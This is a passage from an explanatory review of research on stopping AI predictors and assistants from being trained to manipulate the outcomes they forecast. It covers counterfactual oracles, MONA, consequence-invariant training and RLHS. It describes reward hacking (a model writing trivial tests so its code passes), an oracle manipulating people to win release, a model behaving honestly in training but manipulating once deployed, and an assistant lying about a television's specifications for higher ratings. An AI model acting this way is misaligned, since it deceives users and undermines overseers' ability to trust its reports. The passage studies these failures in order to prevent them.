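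Ordinary gradient descent passed this test by learning to predict 0. Each update depends only on the current error, which on average pushes the prediction towards 0. The reduction in error comes one step after the prediction that caused it, and the update doesn't connect the two.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically compares them. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including everything they have learned, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction happened to be above 0.5 could therefore rank in the best fifth and be copied, even though gradient descent would never have pushed it towards that prediction. With population-based training, learners often failed the test.

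A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past choice. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round, so an agent trained to value only the present reward should always defect. Some agents trained with the outer loop cooperated instead, as did some trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Cooperation was a failure in this test because it meant that training had rewarded a later effect the designers intended to exclude.

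In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than those trained without it. They also changed the mix of users more for the same level of performance. Krueger and colleagues built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the result is evidence of how selection can affect a recommender, but not of how easily real readers change.

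Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that predicts 0.6 for the second number then lowers the next error of the learner that takes its place. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy it influenced in time to benefit. Swapping worked in both simple tests but not in the news simulation. It also depends on the copies not affecting one another, and users of the same platform often would.

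These learners were tiny by today's standards, and the experiments don't show how often selection has this effect in practice. But developers do choose between models by how people respond to them. For example, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users in a trial seemed to like it.

### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

One way to score forecasts on real outcomes without rewarding their influence is to score only forecasts that have no influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its confinement.

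In the counterfactual oracle design, a random event E occasionally hides the oracle's answer so that nobody ever reads it. When this happens, an automated system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and is switched off before people read the answer.

Let ε be the probability that the answer is hidden, o the answer and F the quantity it predicts. The expected reward is

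ε × E[S(F, o) | E].

When E occurs, nobody reads the answer, so F doesn't depend on o. The usual guarantee of a proper scoring rule therefore applies, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward for manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Changing ε changes the size of the expected reward but not the best answer.

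The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the probability of hiding an answer, ε, is 1%, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. A larger ε speeds up learning but withholds a larger share of answers from the people who asked.

The outcome must also occur and be measured without anyone having read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle could predict this, and its best answer would then depend on how people would react to the second one's answer. The automated scoring system must also be safe from manipulation.

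Another limitation is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was hidden. If investors and consumers saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast.

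For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The average squared error for published forecasts should settle at about 19, because each one falls short by 30% of the company's profit without a forecast.

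Whether this matters depends on how the predictions are used. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead them to prevent what was predicted. A useful answer therefore describes what would happen if nobody heard the warning. But the navigation service from the concert example would still be wrong in the same way as before. The country road would be faster if nobody read the forecast, so the service would recommend it and fill it with cars.

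*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a variant in which the system chooses the answer that would score best in a modelled world where nobody reads it. Answers are hidden only in the model, so real users always get one, but the method relies on the model to predict what would happen without an answer. In both versions, people who expected an answer might react to its absence, so the unread case may differ from ordinary life.

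Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative is a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read but which must choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Its reward may still depend on its effects. For example, if it is asked which share will rise most next week, investors may buy the share it names and make the answer true. The short list limits the harm the oracle can do but doesn't remove its incentive to choose answers for their effects, so the design works best for questions where publishing an answer wouldn't change which answer is best. Each reward must also depend on only one answer, because a series of safe messages could combine into a dangerous one.

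### Excluding chosen causal routes

Hiding an answer prevents all of its effects on people, but developers may want to reward some effects and exclude others. For example, a job-search assistant should get credit for finding a job its user likes, but perhaps not for changing what the user likes.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to identify such incentives. A causal influence diagram has arrows from a system's decision to everything it affects, and onward to its reward. Developers can tell from the diagram alone which variables the system could have an incentive to control. In the job example, the arrows lead from the advice to the user's rating by two routes, one through the jobs found and the other through the user's priorities.

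*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that occur through permitted routes. In this example, the developers specify that the assistant mustn't raise its reward by changing the user's priorities. They estimate what those priorities would have been under some baseline, such as neutral advice, then calculate the reward with the priorities held at that baseline while the jobs still vary with the advice.

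In the three-week example, the assistant earned 15 under the current standard by leaving the user's priorities alone and 16 by promoting free time. If the reward excludes effects that come through changes in the user's priorities, the undemanding jobs are worth only 1 a week instead of 8. Persuasion then earns 2 instead of 16, so the assistant no longer gains by changing the user's mind.

But this objective doesn't penalise changing the user's mind either, so it would allow the best way of presenting well-paid jobs even if that also made the user care more about money. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction between removing an incentive for a behaviour and prohibiting it. They often prefer removing the incentive, because they think people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

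The method needs a correct diagram and a baseline. If the assistant can raise ratings by improving the user's mood, and the developers left that effect out of the diagram, training will still reward it. The developers must also estimate the priorities the user would have had without reading the advice, which they may never observe because the user has already read it. The result can also depend on the choice of baseline. In the school example, excluding the forecast's effect on pupils means fixing the pass rate at its value under some baseline forecast. With a baseline of 0.7, the pass rate is 0.7, so the best report is 0.7. With a baseline of 0, the pass rate is 0.49, so the best report is 0.49, although publishing it would raise the rate to about 0.64.

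### Approval in place of later rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In tasks with many steps, a system can do this by using an early action to make later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this form of reward hacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those several steps later. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer may consider the future when judging an action, but the training signal doesn't include the action's actual later effects.

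Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes tests before the code that must pass them, shows the difference. Suppose a model writes the tests and then the code, and gets a final reward of 1 if the code passes. Its code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and a trivial test every time (the numbers in this example are invented). Ordinary training gives an expected reward of 1 for writing the trivial test and 0.6 for writing thorough ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the overseer might give the thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and the trivial test 0.1. Passing the trivial test later adds nothing to the reward for writing it, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

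Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on test-driven development, loan applications and a gridworld (a simple simulated world made of squares). They conclude that MONA can mitigate reward hacking that takes several steps.

MONA gives up some of reinforcement learning's ability to discover useful actions from their results. Ordinary training could learn from later results that a strange-looking test catches a rare but serious bug, but MONA would discourage the test unless the overseer recognised its value in advance. The loss in performance therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge an action before seeing its results.

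MONA also doesn't prevent influence within a single step, since an answer that persuades the overseer to approve it still gets a higher reward. And if the developers later train the overseer to approve whatever led to high final rewards, its approval could reintroduce the rewards that MONA excludes.

### Banning consequences from the training signal

The most restrictive approach is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a model for the downstream effects of deploying its outputs. Bengio and colleagues propose it for their Predictor, which only estimates probabilities. Separate code determines what to release.

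Their ban covers three parts of training: the objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing between checkpoints (versions saved during training). None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened or someone merely predicts or wants them.

Under this rule, developers may choose between checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. The district's trial of two forecasting models would break the rule, as would population-based training that compared models by their performance in use. Taken literally, the rule also excludes MONA's approval, because the overseer rewards an action for its predicted consequences.

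The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Training may penalise it for misjudging what would happen if the system released a forecast of 0.9, but not for causing a bad outcome by giving that forecast. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the same project, explains that during training the Predictor is asked only what would happen if it gave a specified answer, whatever answer it would really give. It learns to answer each such question without getting credit for choosing among the possible answers.

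A fixed dataset can still reflect the goals of the people who wrote it. A model trained to continue persuasive texts may become persuasive, even without any feedback about its effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to label most text as a record of who said what. The statement "the Earth is flat" would be recorded as a claim made by a certain source, and the Predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, though they think experiments with one could provide useful evidence.

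One way to build the objective uses a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a number as a constant when calculating an update. The objective has two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here D is the fixed dataset and sg is the stop-gradient. Q_past contains the Predictor's beliefs about the data and their causes. Q_future contains its predictions about later events, including the effects of its own answers. The first part fits the beliefs to the data, and the second fits the predictions to those beliefs without changing the beliefs.

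Suppose past bank runs imply that 30% of depositors withdraw their money after a warning, but the Predictor predicts that 50% will do so next time. If training penalised only the squared difference between the two figures and could change both, it would move them towards each other and might settle at 40%. The stop-gradient prevents this penalty from changing the estimate based on past runs, so training can only lower the prediction to 30%.

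### Defining invariance by relabelling the future

A rule against signals based on consequences may be hard to apply to a complicated training process, so Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical condition. It uses reversible relabellings of possible worlds, written σ, that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. The prior is the probability distribution that the designers assume before the Predictor sees any data.

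For a coin that will be tossed tomorrow, σ might swap heads and tails. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if relabelling a question never changes its answer:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the relabelled version of the Predictor Q. A training process is invariant if it is as likely to turn Q into another Predictor Q′ as it is to turn σQ into σQ′. An objective that added a bonus whenever the Predictor's deployment led to heads would not be invariant, because swapping the labels would change which Predictors received it.

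The condition applies to the objective and the training process but not to the Predictor at every stage. A randomly initialised network will almost certainly treat heads and tails a little differently, but training must not add a preference for either.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a random walk. A marker on a line moves one place right or left at each step, and the Predictor announces the probability that it will move right. The true probability equals the announced one as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. The Predictor can therefore send the marker in either direction without losing accuracy. If it always announced 3/4, the marker would move an average of 50 places to the right in 100 steps.

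A Predictor could also steer the marker towards position 10 by announcing 3/4 when the marker was to the left of 10 and 1/4 when it was to the right. Each forecast would be correct. But the walk has a mirror symmetry, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the marker's position. If it announces 3/4 at position 5, it must announce 1/4 at position −5. The steering rule announces 3/4 at both, so it isn't invariant. At position 0, an invariant Predictor must announce 1/2.

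The mirror symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. A Predictor that announced 1/4 to the right of 0 and 3/4 to the left would satisfy the equation while pulling the marker towards 0. This exception, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, matters because holding the marker near 0 makes its future position more predictable, and ordinary accuracy scores can reward that kind of influence.

A second version of the example avoids this by arranging the positions in a circle and shifting the marker by a random amount after deployment. This makes all the positions equivalent, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them.

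### What the proof covers

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities obtained by updating the prior on the fixed dataset, is consequence-invariant. The posterior depends only on the prior and the dataset, and the relabellings change neither. The posterior is the target of training, so a Predictor that matched it would satisfy the condition exactly.

A real Predictor will only approximate this target. Bengio and colleagues call it dangerous if using it behind the release rule would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Their main theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step:

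P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. If C were a million instead, the limit would be 100%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

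If a finite C exists, the theorem follows from these definitions by simple algebra. Its practical value depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. Their argument for a small R is the one about coordinated errors in the chatbot example. They expect a small C because of consequence-invariance. If nothing in training signals which Predictors are dangerous, training could favour the dangerous ones only if they happened to be linked to something else, such as a feature that helps to lower the loss.

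They suggest looking for such connections by comparing models with similar losses and checking whether anything available to the training algorithm, such as gradient size, predicts a measurable proxy for danger. A strong prediction would be evidence that C is large. But nobody can calculate C or R directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue informally that an objective that rewards preferred futures would violate the symmetry condition. They haven't shown that obeying the ban guarantees the condition, or that the stop-gradient objective satisfies it. They also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the release rule. If the dataset contained too little information about a danger, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still cause harm.

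### Could a model trained on fixed data exploit its influence?

Hudson's third route, generalisation from historical data, remains open even if developers remove every reward for consequences. A model that never affected its training data may still be able to affect the world once people use its answers. Its behaviour then depends on what it learned, and it could have learned any of several methods that produce the same predictions on the training data.

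Some critics of prediction-only AI expect a sufficiently general model to exploit its influence over the outcomes it predicts. To predict well in difficult domains, they argue, a model must learn to make many internal choices that serve accuracy, such as which evidence to examine and how long to spend on a problem. If it later gains the ability to make its predictions come true, using that ability would be the natural extension of what it has learned.

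The main reply is that gradient descent on a fixed dataset weakens any part of a model that begins to sacrifice current accuracy to make later predictions easier. The sacrifice raises the current loss and brings no later benefit. With on-policy feedback, the later benefit could offset the higher loss.

This reply works for a model that tries to exploit its influence during training, but not for one that predicts honestly in training and changes its behaviour only when it recognises that people are using its answers. Such a model would have the same training loss as one that always predicts honestly. Defenders of predictors answer that the same is true of a model that crashes or displays a random picture once deployed, so one would need a specific reason to expect manipulation. They add that a model would probably be bad at recognising deployment before it became good at it, and training would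 penalise it for acting on those early mistakes.

The critics' particular reason is that seeking accuracy by any available means, unlike crashing, might be a simple extension of what training rewards. But the choice of dataset doesn't settle the empirical question of whether gradient descent would find that extension or a model that just estimates probabilities. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the critics are claiming that C or R may be large. Bengio and colleagues also cite recent evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them, which weakens the assurance that a model seeking accuracy by any means would reveal itself in training.

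Hudson's toy experiment provides a little evidence, since blocking the training signal that passed through the principal's choice reduced the manipulation. Hudson compares blocking this signal to training on historical data alone. But the experiment started with a small model that had learned to manipulate through direct training, so it can't show whether a capable model trained only on fixed data would start manipulating.

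Another objection is that a Predictor may need to act in the world to learn how the world works. Records of past forecasts and what followed are often not enough to separate a forecast's effects from the knowledge behind it, as in the bank analyst example. Consequence-invariant training gives up reinforcement learning's ability to test causes by trying different actions. The fixed dataset can include other people's experiments and Bengio and colleagues' artificial examples of interventions, but it is unclear whether these would teach the Predictor enough about untested situations. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating answers about such hypothetical situations is an open problem.

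### Later datasets and later models

The dataset is fixed only for a single training run. After people use a Predictor, the next dataset may contain the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues allow this if developers record those effects as ordinary observations and use them only to train a later Predictor. They argue that the earlier Predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data, because it isn't trained on that data.

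That answers the concern about a reward within one run, but the data can still drift over many runs whenever developers retrain a model on records from a world it has changed. The new records may also be useful as evidence of how people respond to forecasts, provided that they show which forecasts the system released and why.

Selection between runs is harder to avoid. A company that kept the designs its customers liked and dropped the others would be running an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested, except that comparisons would be years apart instead of training steps apart. Bengio and colleagues' description of consequence-invariant training excludes this too, because it doesn't allow deployment outcomes to influence the selection of future Predictors.

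Taken strictly, that would prevent a company from replacing a Predictor because its answers had harmed people. The company could change the release rule, which is allowed to consider consequences. But if the fault lay in the Predictor, the company would have to find it using the fixed dataset or add the harmful episode to the next dataset as an observation. It is hard to imagine a developer designing new models without considering how well its past ones worked, and even a few decisions made on that basis would select for effects to some extent.

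### Certifying the invariance

An outsider would struggle to check that a training process is consequence-invariant. To show a violation, they would have to find a relabelling that preserves the prior and the past but changes how training treats a Predictor. The random walk has an obvious relabelling, its mirror image, but there is no obvious one for a bank's customers, creditors and regulators. Bengio and colleagues accept that the condition is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour and may need to be relaxed. They hope that developers can instead construct an objective that satisfies it by definition.

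The condition is also weaker where the future is less symmetrical. If a bank has a 20% chance of failing, no permitted relabelling can swap failure with survival as a whole, because the two have different probabilities. A relabelling could swap failure with an equally likely subset of the outcomes in which the bank survives, but that subset may be hard to describe in any question the Predictor can answer. The protection therefore depends on how many such relabellings the Predictor's language can express, which Bengio and colleagues haven't analysed.

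The prior can even make steering count as consequence-invariant. In the random walk, swapping left and right preserves the prior only because the designers treated all possible announcements as equally likely. If they had instead been certain from the start that the Predictor would steer the marker towards position 10, the posterior would predict this steering. A Predictor that matched the posterior would then steer and still be consequence-invariant, because the posterior always is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They therefore require a neutral prior and data that nobody selected to produce a particular effect, but they don't provide a test for either.

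Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their July 2026 paper. They specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. In their March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but report no results from a trained Predictor.

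## Measuring and rewarding downstream effects

Hospitals usually use prediction models to improve patients' outcomes, and accuracy tests can miss serious harm to patients. Under consequence-invariant training, a developer could not choose between models based on those outcomes. This is the main argument for measuring downstream effects and, in some cases, rewarding them.

### An accurate model that harms patients

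*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre that has been treating everyone decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting, while continuing to give it to patients it doesn't help.

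Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with each kind of tumour (the numbers are invented). The model learns from the old records to forecast a survival probability of 0.8 for slow-growing tumours and 0.5 for fast-growing ones.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
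| Overall survival | 65% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Brier loss | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The AUC, a standard measure of medical prediction models, is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the AUC rises, because their deaths widen the gap between the two groups. The Brier loss doesn't change, because a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies.

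Calibration does reveal a change, since the model forecast 0.5 for the fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But the forecast would have been off by just as much if survival had risen to 70%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's chances. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign that a model is useful.

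Retraining would remove even this warning. The new model would forecast 0.3 for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. Its AUC would be 0.75 and its Brier loss would fall to 0.185, but survival would stay at 55%.

Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a centre treated nobody before it adopted the model, then used it to treat patients with poor forecasts. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would rise from 30% to 50%, but the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. If the centre judged the model by its AUC, it might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

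Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many such cases and found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually strong. They also worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. The answer depends on the earlier treatment policy and on whether the predicted outcome is a good one. Their rules assume that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They offer the rules for diagnosing past deployments and don't recommend using them to approve new models.

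### Comparing people with and without the model

Comparing survival before and after the centre adopts the model can miss the harm it causes if something else changes at the same time. In the example, the comparison would normally show a fall from 65% to 55%. But if a new drug arrived at the same time and raised everyone's survival by ten percentage points, the centre would see 65% both before and after, and might conclude that the model was harmless.

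Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose some doctors or clinics to receive the model's predictions and withhold them from the others. They compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups, including those whom the model advised against treating. With the new drug in use everywhere, survival would be 75% without the model and 65% with it, so the trial would reveal the harm. Randomising doctors instead of patients also helps keep the groups separate, because a doctor who has seen the model's predictions for some patients may treat others differently.

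This kind of trial measures the total effect of introducing a model, but not how the outcome would respond to a different forecast. To measure that, researchers have to vary the forecast itself, for example by having the school announce different chances of passing to randomly chosen classes. Some pupils would then get a forecast that the school believed to be wrong, whereas withholding forecasts only leaves people as they were.

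A comparison group can also provide data for retraining. If the model never influenced these patients' care, their records still show how tumour growth relates to survival under the old treatment policy. The counterfactual oracle described earlier similarly keeps its own influence out of its training data by learning only from answers that nobody has read.

### Testing for an effect before building a model

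Before training a model, developers may want to know whether predictions affect the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that assigns each case a yes or no prediction by coin toss. Someone then uses the predictions as usual, for example by granting or refusing loans, and records what happens. If the outcome is much more common in one of the two prediction groups than in the other, the predictions affected it. The coin toss rules out the problem in the bank analyst example, where forecasts matched outcomes without affecting them.

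The test compares the groups using a chi-squared test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. Let a and b be the probabilities of the outcome after the two predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, N is about 190. If they are 0.5 and 0.51, it is about 19,200, because a difference one tenth as large requires roughly 100 times as many cases.

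These figures are too low to detect the effect reliably. The formula gives the number of cases at which the expected difference equals the detection threshold, so random variation would leave about half of such trials below it. To detect the effect 80% of the time, researchers would need about twice as many cases, or roughly 390 per group in the first example.

Gower-Winter and Krempl mostly tested the method on existing datasets to which they had added artificial effects. For a real case, they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Using all the records, they found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several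 sizes to see how often the test reported an effect.

| Sample size | Men's section | Women's section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

The effect in the men's section was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test missed it almost half the time even with 100,000 records. The test seems to have had a low rate of false alarms in the women's section, but the only evidence that position had no effect there is that the same test didn't detect one in the full data. An item's position is also only a rough stand-in for a prediction about a person.

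The test assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a favourable prediction encouraged half the people and made the other half complacent, the two effects could cancel out and the test would find nothing. A positive result is therefore good evidence of an effect, but a negative result doesn't rule one out.

### How much power a platform has

When a company can choose among many possible systems, its users may want to know how much any of them could change people's behaviour. The measure that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose is

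P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all users u.

Here F is the set of actions the company could take, z(u) describes user u now, z_f(u) describes that user if the company took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. For a video service, z might be the hours a person spends watching a certain kind of video. If changing the recommendations led half the users to watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average viewing time would stay the same, but performative power would be at least one hour.

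Researchers usually measure the difference between group averages because nobody can observe the same user under two systems at once. Opposite effects cancel in such averages, so a measured average effect is a lower limit on performative power.

The measure also limits what a company can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that accounting for its effects can reduce a company's loss by at most 4LP compared with training on existing data, where L limits how much the loss changes when the data change. The bound is informative mainly when P is close to zero. In the school example, announcing 0 instead of 0.7 would lower the pass rate from 0.7 to 0.49. If higher forecasts never cause a pupil to fail, P is 0.21 and the theorem allows a gain of up to 0.84, but the actual gain from the best forecast was 0.009.

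Hardt and colleagues also show that, in a simple model, a company's power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. Personalisation increases this power, and competition can reduce it to zero. If the competitors collude, they can regain the power of a monopoly.

### Measuring the power of a search engine

The first practical test of this measure came from a dispute over Google's search results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service and moving rivals down the page. To measure how much such changes affect clicks, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. The extension hid each page for about 40 milliseconds while rearranging it, too briefly for users to notice.

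Eighty-five people used the extension over five months, and the analysis covers 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks on the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. When it swapped the first and third results, that share fell by 27 percentage points, or more than half. Google's performative power over clicks on its top result is therefore at least 0.27 by this measure.

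Ads and shopping boxes added to the effect. On pages where Google normally showed a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding the box and ads reduced that result's clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain and less general because these pages accounted for only 3.2% of the events.

In every arrangement, the result at the top received the most clicks on average. If a search engine measured relevance by clicks, the clicks could therefore confirm its ranking even if it had put the wrong result first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found signs that Google's order reflected relevance to some degree, since Google's original first result received more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension moved them there.

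The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, so they may not represent most users. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The experiment measured where people clicked, not whether they found what they wanted. It shows that Google can redirect a great deal of traffic, but a court would need other evidence to decide whether a particular change harmed users or competitors.

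### When experiments mislead or cannot be run

The search experiment assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what people do in another. If people often found poor results at the top, they might stop trusting the first result, which would affect later searches in every group. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore made only small changes. They report that a similar experiment on Bing, part of the evidence in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because its changes made the results noticeably worse.

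Interference between users is a bigger problem for the navigation service from the concert example. Suppose the main road takes 35 minutes, and the country road takes 20 minutes plus 2 minutes for every 10% of drivers who use it. If the service recommends the country road to a random 10% of drivers, they get home in 22 minutes, and the recommendation appears to save them 13 minutes. If the service then recommends the road to everyone and they all take it, the journey takes 40 minutes. The service could instead switch its recommendations on and off for whole evenings chosen at random, but each evening would then provide only one data point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an effect measured on individuals is a valid lower limit on a platform's power only if users don't affect one another.

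Slow outcomes also delay evaluation. A school district that predicts graduation may wait years to learn whether its model helped, and by then it may have replaced the model. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that researchers can either wait for every outcome or test the model on only those already known, but an early test can be wrong. In lending, for instance, defaults become known before full repayments, so the early records would contain too many defaults.

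Some experiments would also be wrong to run. Assigning predictions at random in palliative care could deny treatment to patients it would have saved. A trial that withholds a new model is easier to justify, because the comparison group still gets existing care and doctors don't yet know whether the model is any better. The search experiment posed little risk to its participants. They had agreed to take part, and the extension never recorded what they searched for.

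Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if its effect is too small to detect with the available cases and no other method can test for it. That seems too strict for low-stakes uses. A trial that finds no effect still limits how large the effect could plausibly be, and that limit may be enough for a shop, though a hospital would need a much tighter one.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

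Developers can also use effects as a training signal. In the usual method, people rate an assistant's answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer is advice, they must guess how well the advice will turn out, and the answer can distort that guess. Training then rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic about its advice.

To remove this incentive, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), simulate the consequences of an answer before asking for a rating. After the assistant answers, a language model playing the user decides what to do. A language model acting as a world model then simulates the result. The evaluator sees the result and rates the conversation.

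In their main example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the shopper buys it and leaves pleased, whereas a shopper told the truth leaves with nothing. An immediate rating is therefore likely to favour the false claim. A rating given in hindsight favours the honest answer, because the false claim led the shopper to pay for a television that doesn't meet the requirement.

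Liang and colleagues measured the real value of the advice with a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have done scores 0.67.

They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the users and the outcomes. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings of its shopping advice, its average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its utility fell to −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its utility was higher, at 0.18.

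The researchers then tested the two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one version of the assistant about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
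|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. These results are good evidence that hindsight training produced better advice for real people in this task. They are weaker evidence about training on real people's feedback, because a language model supplied all the training ratings. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read answers that the assistants had generated in advance.

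Hindsight training on the shopping task also made Llama-3-8B somewhat more truthful on other tasks. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

### What a simulated outcome can miss

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to deceive. If its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the user, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about a product. Developers can ensure this independence by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 they got with immediate ratings.

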